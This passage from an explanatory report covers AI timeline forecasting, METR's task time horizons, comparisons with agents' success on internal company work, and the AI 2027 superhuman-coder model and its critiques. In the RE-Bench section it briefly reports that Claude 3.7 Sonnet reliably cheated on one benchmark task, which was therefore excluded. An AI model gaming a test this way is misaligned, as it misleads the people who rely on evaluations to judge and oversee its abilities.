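The opposite mistake is to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an example in 1983. They had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break after an invasion. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

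Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that people commit the conjunction fallacy when they rely on intuition about AI, because they underestimate how much a long list of requirements lowers the odds. Ten steps that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. But *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's argument, warns that people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may find a misleading chain of probabilities more persuasive.

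The conjunction fallacy is a fair criticism of anyone who reads a scenario such as *AI 2027*, finds each event a natural result of the last, and concludes that the whole story will probably come true on time. It is a weaker criticism of *AI 2027* itself, which forecast the milestones separately and gave very wide ranges. It is also weaker when the steps depend on each other. If automated coding made automated research 95% likely within two years, adding the second step would hardly lower the odds, provided the forecast allowed those two extra years.

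### Forecasts with conditions attached

Some forecasts exclude certain possibilities. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for the superhuman coder assumes no large-scale catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption to supply chains.

Suppose a forecaster gives some capability a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and 10% if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A newspaper that reported the 60% without the condition would overstate the forecast by 15 percentage points.

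The 2043 paper, by contrast, includes the risks of derailment in its chain of steps. A figure nearer 1.1% than its estimate of 0.4% is therefore a better comparison with a forecast that assumes no slowdown, war or disaster.

A condition also changes how to interpret a miss. If 2030 passes without the capability and nobody has slowed AI down, the miss counts against the 60% forecast. If governments stopped large training runs in 2028, the miss is weak evidence about whether the forecaster was right about the technology, though it can still count against a forecaster who thought a slowdown very unlikely. If the capability arrives on time despite a slowdown, the forecaster probably underestimated how fast AI would progress.

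Partial slowdowns are the difficult cases. A loosely worded condition can excuse almost any miss, since some company is always short of chips or delaying a model for safety reasons. A rough test is whether the slowdown was long enough to account for the delay. OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 was a self-imposed slowdown, but it could not explain a milestone arriving a year late. Forecasters can avoid most of these arguments by stating in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

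The "no slowdown" condition has a subtler problem, because governments are more likely to step in if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. If nobody has stepped in by 2030, progress is therefore more likely to have been slow. A forecast for that case should be somewhat later than a forecast of what would happen if governments always left AI alone. Forecasters who attach the condition usually seem to mean the second kind of forecast, which nobody will be able to check if a slowdown does occur.

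## Reliable agentic work: how long a task AI can finish

Before AI can replace a company's programmers, it has to be able to finish long tasks without human help. Forecasters usually track this ability with METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI may need only a few minutes.

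### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules worked out from examples, takes about an hour. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours. Software scores every attempt.

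To find out how long the tasks take people, METR collected more than 800 attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These professionals had about five years' experience on average but did not know the projects beforehand. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on.

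Each AI agent then tries every task about eight times. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure and fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, whatever the value of β. The curve depends on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so going from a one-hour task to a two-hour one counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty.

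The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which works out as *h* / 4^(1/β). OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much shorter it can be. METR's figures for the model, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8, which fixes the rest of the curve:

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
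|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

GPT-5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it is reliable only on tasks much shorter than those it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR doesn't have enough data to measure horizons at very high success rates with any confidence.

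Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model of the decline, in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by the 50% horizon. Under this model the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured figure is 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed short tasks more often than it would have if the risk were constant.

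Ord also converted the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons into a delay. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it is two doublings behind. If both double every seven months, AI would need 14 months to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 80% of the time.

### How fast the horizon has grown

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months) over that period, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate barely affected the trend.

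METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the expanded set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year if it doubles every 207 days, 7 if every 131 days, and 17 if every 89 days. Extending the trend from different start dates therefore gives very different forecasts within two or three years.

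The new tasks explain part of the faster growth. On the old tasks, the doubling times for the same two periods were 165 and 109 days. The change raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
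| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR later put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 help show how reliable these numbers are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals normally differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out failed human attempts,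 which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, an error that would affect the trend.

The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tests METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, fitted it to 26 AIs, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 probably came from passing through this easier range. The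 growth from one hour to twelve can't be explained this way, because Fithian's curve is close to METR's straight line there.

### Why METR is running out of tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond them and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate a lot, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs up to 66 hours.

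*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures behind that estimate. The test had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. The human times are also less certain for long tasks, because in January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

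In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March this forecast seemed far too cautious, and Cotra guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra also doubts that the concept works for very long tasks. Several people could not do an hour-long debugging task much faster than one, because each step depends on the one before. But a team can usually divide up a project that would take one person several months. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might handle much longer projects by having some agents manage while others did the pieces. Cotra expected this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take a person two months. A colleague at METR suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a large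 team instead of one person.

METR's evaluations of Anthropic's newer models show the problem getting worse. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

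By September, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, it was relying mainly on other evidence: the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee (METR, 2026). It also ran a few tests of its own. In one, an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Another is a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and a third tests reasoning about concepts.

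### METR's November update

METR revisited the time horizon on 20 November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that measuring those capabilities is getting harder. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's January range but well below Cotra's March guess of 100 hours.

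The models did much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised how AI benchmarks are used, welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

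This matters for the forecasts because METR's original tasks are all scored automatically, and AI tends to improve fastest on work that is easy to measure. Kwa and colleagues had tried to check for this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. However, the messier tasks were also scored automatically, so the comparison provides little evidence about work that only a person can judge.

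### Naam's comparison with real work

The most direct sceptical test so far uses records of what AI agents do inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam compared the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with agents' success on real work at OpenAI and Google. He found that the 80% horizons from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the curve in *AI 2027*, the ratios were 111 and 114.

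METR had not measured the newest models directly, so Naam used estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons. The ratios of 33 and 41 match each company's results with the estimated horizon of the model concerned. Naam also made a comparison with the best models available on 1 September 2026, whose estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which must therefore be about 12 minutes:

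1,602 minutes / 12 minutes ≈ 133

At a ratio of 177, Google's internal horizon is about 9 minutes. A forecaster relying on the benchmark trend would expect an agent to succeed 80% of the time on jobs that take a person more than three working days. In practice, the agents reached that success rate only on jobs that take a person about ten minutes.

*AI 2027* does worse partly because it had already forecast longer horizons than METR measured. One commenter on tdo's post read the scenario's 80% horizon for the end of 2025 as four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which then led METR's chart, had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, which suggests an 80% horizon of about an hour. So *AI 2027* would have been too optimistic by a factor of three or four even if benchmark tasks were exactly like real work.

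### What OpenAI's records contain

The data behind the comparison come mainly from OpenAI's 18 November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. OpenAI's researchers hand tasks to coding agents, and the company records how often the agents finish without a person intervening. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46%, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes these as delegated research tasks, so they exclude tasks the researchers chose to do themselves.

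Agents' success varies a great deal between parts of a researcher's job, which a single time horizon doesn't show. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, which involve monitoring a model while it trains. They failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs a model after training.

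OpenAI's earlier figures, from September, show that a person stepped in at least once during over half of the tasks that agents worked on for four to eight hours and completed successfully (Fortune, 2026). Those hours are the agents' time, so they are not comparable with METR's human hours. The Rundown AI also pointed out that the September charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If many of those tasks were failures, the published success rates were too high.

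The 46% figure gives a rough check on Naam's 12 minutes. If success on OpenAI's tasks fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did on METR's benchmark, a 46% success rate at about three hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. That is about twice Naam's figure but far shorter than 26.7 hours. Under the same assumption, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks would be a little over two hours.

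### Does the ECI conversion mislead?

One objection to Naam's comparison is that the ECI is a poor guide to time horizons because it averages over very different abilities. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. A forecaster who converts the overall score into a horizon for software tasks therefore gives the model some credit for its mathematical ability.

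The conversion can be checked against a measurement in METR's November update. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, its 80% horizon should be four to six times shorter, or roughly 7 to 10 hours. The conversion gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, so it was probably three or four times too high. Using 7 to 10 hours instead reduces the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to between 33 and 50. The objection therefore holds for Naam's largest figures for the benchmark trend but has little effect on the ratio of 33.

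Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the two sides time different people. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's tasks presumably take two to four hours for researchers who know the company's code. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real fixes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would.

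At the 50% level, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times OpenAI's roughly two hours. Measuring tasks by the insiders' time would shrink that gap to less than fourfold, and might close it. METR's range comes from only a few tasks, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the benchmark and the company's records may disagree much less than they seem to. Naam's practical warning still holds, because a manager deciding what to hand to an agent considers how long the job would take someone on the team, and by that standard the horizon is far shorter than METR's chart suggests.

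### Impossible tasks

Some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. The instructions may be contradictory, the data may be missing, or the idea may not work. METR removes tasks from its benchmark when it finds them confusing or wrongly scored, but researchers still encounter such tasks in their work.

Even a small share of impossible tasks has a huge effect on the 80% horizon. GPT-5's curve from METR's benchmark gives an illustration:

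| Share of tasks nobody could finish | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 137 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10% | 104 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15% | 88 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20% | 73 minutes | none |

If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success, however short the tasks were. If 15% were impossible, the measured 80% horizon would be less than a fifth of its true length, while the 50% horizon would lose only about a third. Naam's choice of the 80% level is therefore unfortunate, because faulty tasks distort it much more than the 50% level. Impossible tasks would also explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon is only 12 minutes when its 50% horizon is over two hours.

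Whether the objection succeeds depends on how many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI could estimate by having people attempt a random sample of the failures. A sceptic can fairly reply that noticing an impossible request is part of the job. A good employee who receives contradictory instructions asks for clarification, and OpenAI's measure would count an agent that did the same as needing an intervention.

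### Is Anthropic ahead?

Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic may have better agents. Its models had the longest horizons on METR's chart for much of 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, which suggests that its agents are doing something useful. Outsiders have little evidence to judge this by, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam considers the redactions irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish the same kind of data as OpenAI.

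Public evidence suggests that Anthropic has a modest lead over OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software version of the ECI, three points above GPT-6 Astra. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) are 20 points apart, so three points correspond to about two months of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, Anthropic's would be about 1.5 times as long as OpenAI's, far too small a lead to close a 33-fold gap.

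Anthropic's public models also have difficulty with real work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index. Anthropic may have much stronger models that it has not released, and so may OpenAI.

### Is the gap growing?

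Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. This claim is a more serious challenge to short timelines than the ratios are. If the horizon on real work stayed 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, it would always be about five doublings behind. Agents would then reach any given horizon on real work a year and a half later than on the benchmark at 3.6 months per doubling, or nearly three years later at seven months per doubling. If the gap widened, the delay would grow each year.

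OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks support the forecasters better. If the curve stayed equally steep, a rise in success from 23% to 46% would mean that the 50% horizon had grown 3.5-fold to sixfold since March. METR's latest doubling time implies about a fourfold increase in seven months. So agents seem to have improved on the longer tasks about as fast as on the benchmark, even if their 80% horizon hardly moved. Both can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks but still fail a minority of short ones, as would happen if some tasks were impossible.

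Staff may also be handing over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. This effect could be large because success rates vary by type of work. If OpenAI's researchers delegated training-run checks and complex inference coding in equal numbers, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If they shifted to one check for every four coding tasks, the rate would fall to 36% without the agents getting any worse.

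Selection can also inflate the agents' success rate. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect an agent to manage and keep the rest, so 46% is probably higher than the success rate would be on all their two-to-four-hour tasks. The rate on all tasks is what matters for replacing the researchers. The cleanest way to measure progress would be to save the tasks that staff delegated in March, with the code as it stood then, and give them to each new model. Without a fixed set, a change in OpenAI's success rate could come from the agents or from the work that people choose to give them.

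## From benchmark scores to a superhuman coder: the AI 2027 calculation

The April 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027* is the most fully documented estimate of when a single milestone will be reached. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. They published their inputs, reasoning and code, so critics could rerun the calculation and look for faults. The forecast uses two models. The time-horizon model extends METR's trend until it reaches the length of task a superhuman coder would need to handle. The gaps model applies the benchmarks-plus-gaps method, starting from METR's RE-Bench. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran the gaps model with its own estimates.

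### Extending the time horizon

The time-horizon model starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's seven-month doubling time since 2019 and the faster growth since 2024, which was based on only a few models.

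Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time, or about 240 hours. People fail some of METR's tasks too, and METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so Jurkovic thought AI might overtake programmers well before it could do year-long projects. Lifland's median was ten years, or 20,000 working hours. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real tasks timed on the best engineers. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its testers were new to the projects, so Lifland raised the requirement twentyfold.

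The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the curve. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. Under superexponential growth, as they modelled it, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave each of these shapes a 45% chance, and Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both left 10% for subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

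*T* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

The central values give these times, before any allowance for AI speeding up its own development:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required 80% horizon | 20,000 hours | 240 hours |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Exponential growth | 73 months | 45 months |
| Superexponential growth | 37 months | 29 months |
| Subexponential growth | 168 months | 71 months |

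Lifland's requirement is more than 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but under superexponential growth it takes only eight months longer to reach. The shape of the growth curve matters much more, since it can halve or double Lifland's waiting time.

The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have their best models before the public does. Finally, it accounts for AI speeding up the research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI assistance would speed up only the algorithms. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. The speed-up grows on the way to a superhuman coder, so later months of progress take less calendar time.

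### Starting from RE-Bench

RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, but Lifland and Jurkovic used only five. They left out one because a model could score well on it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

The tasks have a continuous score rather than a pass mark. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which they estimated to be about the best human's average score. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, reached 1.5 during 2026.

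Models have since improved quickly on these tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's public records, gives success rates of 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures cover all seven tasks and count a model as successful if it roughly reaches the average human score. That is much easier than reaching the forecasters' threshold of 1.5, so the figures don't show that RE-Bench is saturated by their standard. But such a large rise in a year suggests that this part of the forecast was not far off, so most of the remaining disagreement is about what comes afterwards.

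### The list of gaps

Each gap ends in a milestone that includes all the previous ones. The table gives each forecaster's median, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, with the 80% range in brackets.

| Gap | What the AI must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
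| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines of code, in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies do | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
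| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other gaps | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

For the time-horizon gap, Lifland guessed that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, and that the next milestone required about 90 hours. That is roughly five doublings, which at three months each take about 15 months, close to the simulated median of 18.

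Each run of the simulation draws a date for RE-Bench saturation and a size for every gap, with a correlation of 0.7 between the sizes. It then adds up the gaps and works through the total at a speed that rises as AI does more of the research. If no superhuman coder has appeared by 2029, the simulation halves the growth in computing power, because companies may be unable to keep raising their spending so fast.

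Calculating by hand from Lifland's central values gives nearly the same answer as the full simulation. The range for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, which puts the central value at about the end of 2026. With AI's help, the 42.5 months of progress take about 22 calendar months. Subtracting a month for the companies' lead over the public gives autumn 2028, compared with December 2028 in the simulation.

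### The results and the May correction

| Median date (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | August 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | not run |
| Gaps model, April 2025 | December 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | January 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | November 2033 (2027–after 2050) |
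| Time-horizon model, May 2025 | February 2029 (2026–2052) | not updated | not run |
| Gaps model, May 2025 | March 2030 (2026–2095) | not updated | not updated |

Lifland made the May corrections after feedback on the model from Peter Johnson. They moved the time-horizon median 18 months later and the gaps median 15 months later. The largest change better allowed for diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance in algorithms needs more research effort than the last. It added 13 months in the time-horizon model and 8 in the gaps model.

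Another change let growth become superexponential partway through a run. In April, each run had superexponential growth either from the start or not at all. In May, the chance that growth had become superexponential was 25% at the start and rose as the horizon lengthened. This added five months to the time-horizon model's median and made almost no difference to the gaps model, which extends the trend over a shorter stretch.

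### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of both models, mostly about the superexponential curve. As the number of doublings grows, their total duration approaches *T* / (1 − *r*), which is 45 months for the forecast's central values. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon at the end of 2028, even without any help from AI.

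The horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever its starting value. If the best AI in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter, and the other inputs were unchanged, the horizon would reach Lifland's ten-year requirement only eight months later. titotal also objected that the forecasters barely justified the 10% figure and allowed for no uncertainty in it, although it strongly affects the result. Lifland's May version did add a range for it.

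AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in December 2025, rejects the nanosecond example. If doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also move the whole curve to a later date. The first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would then take about 16 years, and AI would need about 160 years to get back to 15 minutes. This answers the example well, but it doesn't explain why the horizon should become infinite.

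The group reasons that the time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that could do at least 80% of the tasks people can do, however long those tasks take, would have an infinite 80% horizon. METR made the same point when it introduced the measure. If AI ever becomes that capable, its horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The group adds that very long tasks mostly need the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. On reflection, the group thought it should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

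The argument from infinity is sound, but it gives little indication of when growth starts to accelerate. The horizon could grow exponentially until shortly before AI overtakes people and only then grow faster. The AI Futures Project considers this conceivable but unlikely. Lifland's intuition is that the acceleration becomes substantial somewhere between tasks of weeks and tasks of months. Lifland tested this by guessing how much harder various jumps in task length were. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and comparing weeks with years implied 30%. If those guesses are right, the forecast's fixed 10% reduction was too large for short tasks and too small for long ones.

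### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the time-horizon model backwards from 2025 to see whether it reproduced the past, a test called a backcast. The superexponential version missed METR's measurements badly. The model also implied that AI had once slowed research down, which made no sense because it measured the speed-up against a world without AI.

The backcast exposed a bug. The programme was supposed to increase only the part of the speed-up above 1, but it increased the whole number. Going from 1.1 to 8.5, the two methods give different values at the halfway point:

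Intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Published: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Because AI speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress, overall progress at that point was 2.0 times as fast as in 2024 instead of 1.4 times. The AI Futures Project found that fixing the bug made the median for a superhuman coder about nine months later. It paid titotal $500 under its scheme for rewarding corrections. With Johnson's improvements included, Lifland's time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

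The corrected superexponential curve fits the past measurements well. The group admits that this was partly luck, since nobody had run a backcast before publication. The exponential version now fits the earliest models worse, as expected, because it assumes faster doubling than the long-run average.

Even a good fit would be weak evidence, because METR had measured so few models. titotal drew six curves that all plausibly fit the data, with dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. The group agreed with this part of the critique. If METR's seven-month trend continued without acceleration or help from AI, it would reach Jurkovic's requirement around the end of 2030 and Lifland's in 2034.

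A widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons showed a simplified curve rather than output from the model. Each doubling on the curve was meant to be 15% easier than the last, but the graph contained a separate bug. The group apologised for the bug and accepted that it should have used a real run of the model or labelled the graph more clearly. It also pointed out that the curve rose faster during 2025 than typical runs of the model did, so comparing new AI models with the curve had made the forecast look less successful than it was.

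### Faults in the gaps model

Lifland gave the gaps model much more weight than the time-horizon model, so titotal's objections to it matter more for the published forecast. The simulation used a range of saturation dates entered by each forecaster, not the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench. Lifland's range extended to 2031, although the curve predicted saturation in 2026. The curve also depended on a guess about the highest possible score. If that maximum had been set below 1.5, the curve would never have reached saturation.

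The AI Futures Project defended the guess and the adjustments as reasonable uses of judgement, and clarified the text. But it basically agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose. METR's trend already provided a present-day starting point, and the forecasters had replaced it with guesses about what AI would be like at a later date.

titotal found inconsistencies as well. The model shortened the doubling time to about three months by the time AI saturated RE-Bench, even in runs that were supposed to have a constant doubling time. The group agreed that this was not ideal but thought it had little effect. The estimate for large codebases assumed doublings of about three months too, although in superexponential runs they would have become much faster by then. The group conceded that this might be a mistake. Correcting it would shorten the forecast, so not all of titotal's points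 favour later dates.

### FutureSearch's longer gaps

FutureSearch accepted the structure of the gaps model but forecast a much later date. Dan Schwarz, one of its forecasters, explains why in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. FutureSearch roughly agreed with Lifland and Jurkovic about RE-Bench and expected a shorter time-horizon gap than they did. Nearly all the extra time came from four of the other gaps.

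The biggest disagreement was about work without clear feedback, where FutureSearch expected the gap to take 14 months longer to close. Developers train coding agents with signals such as human ratings and automatic tests. Schwarz argues that if a project takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long to produce good examples of it or check an AI's attempts. RE-Bench also suits agents that rely on constant feedback. In METR's original experiments, agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about three times.

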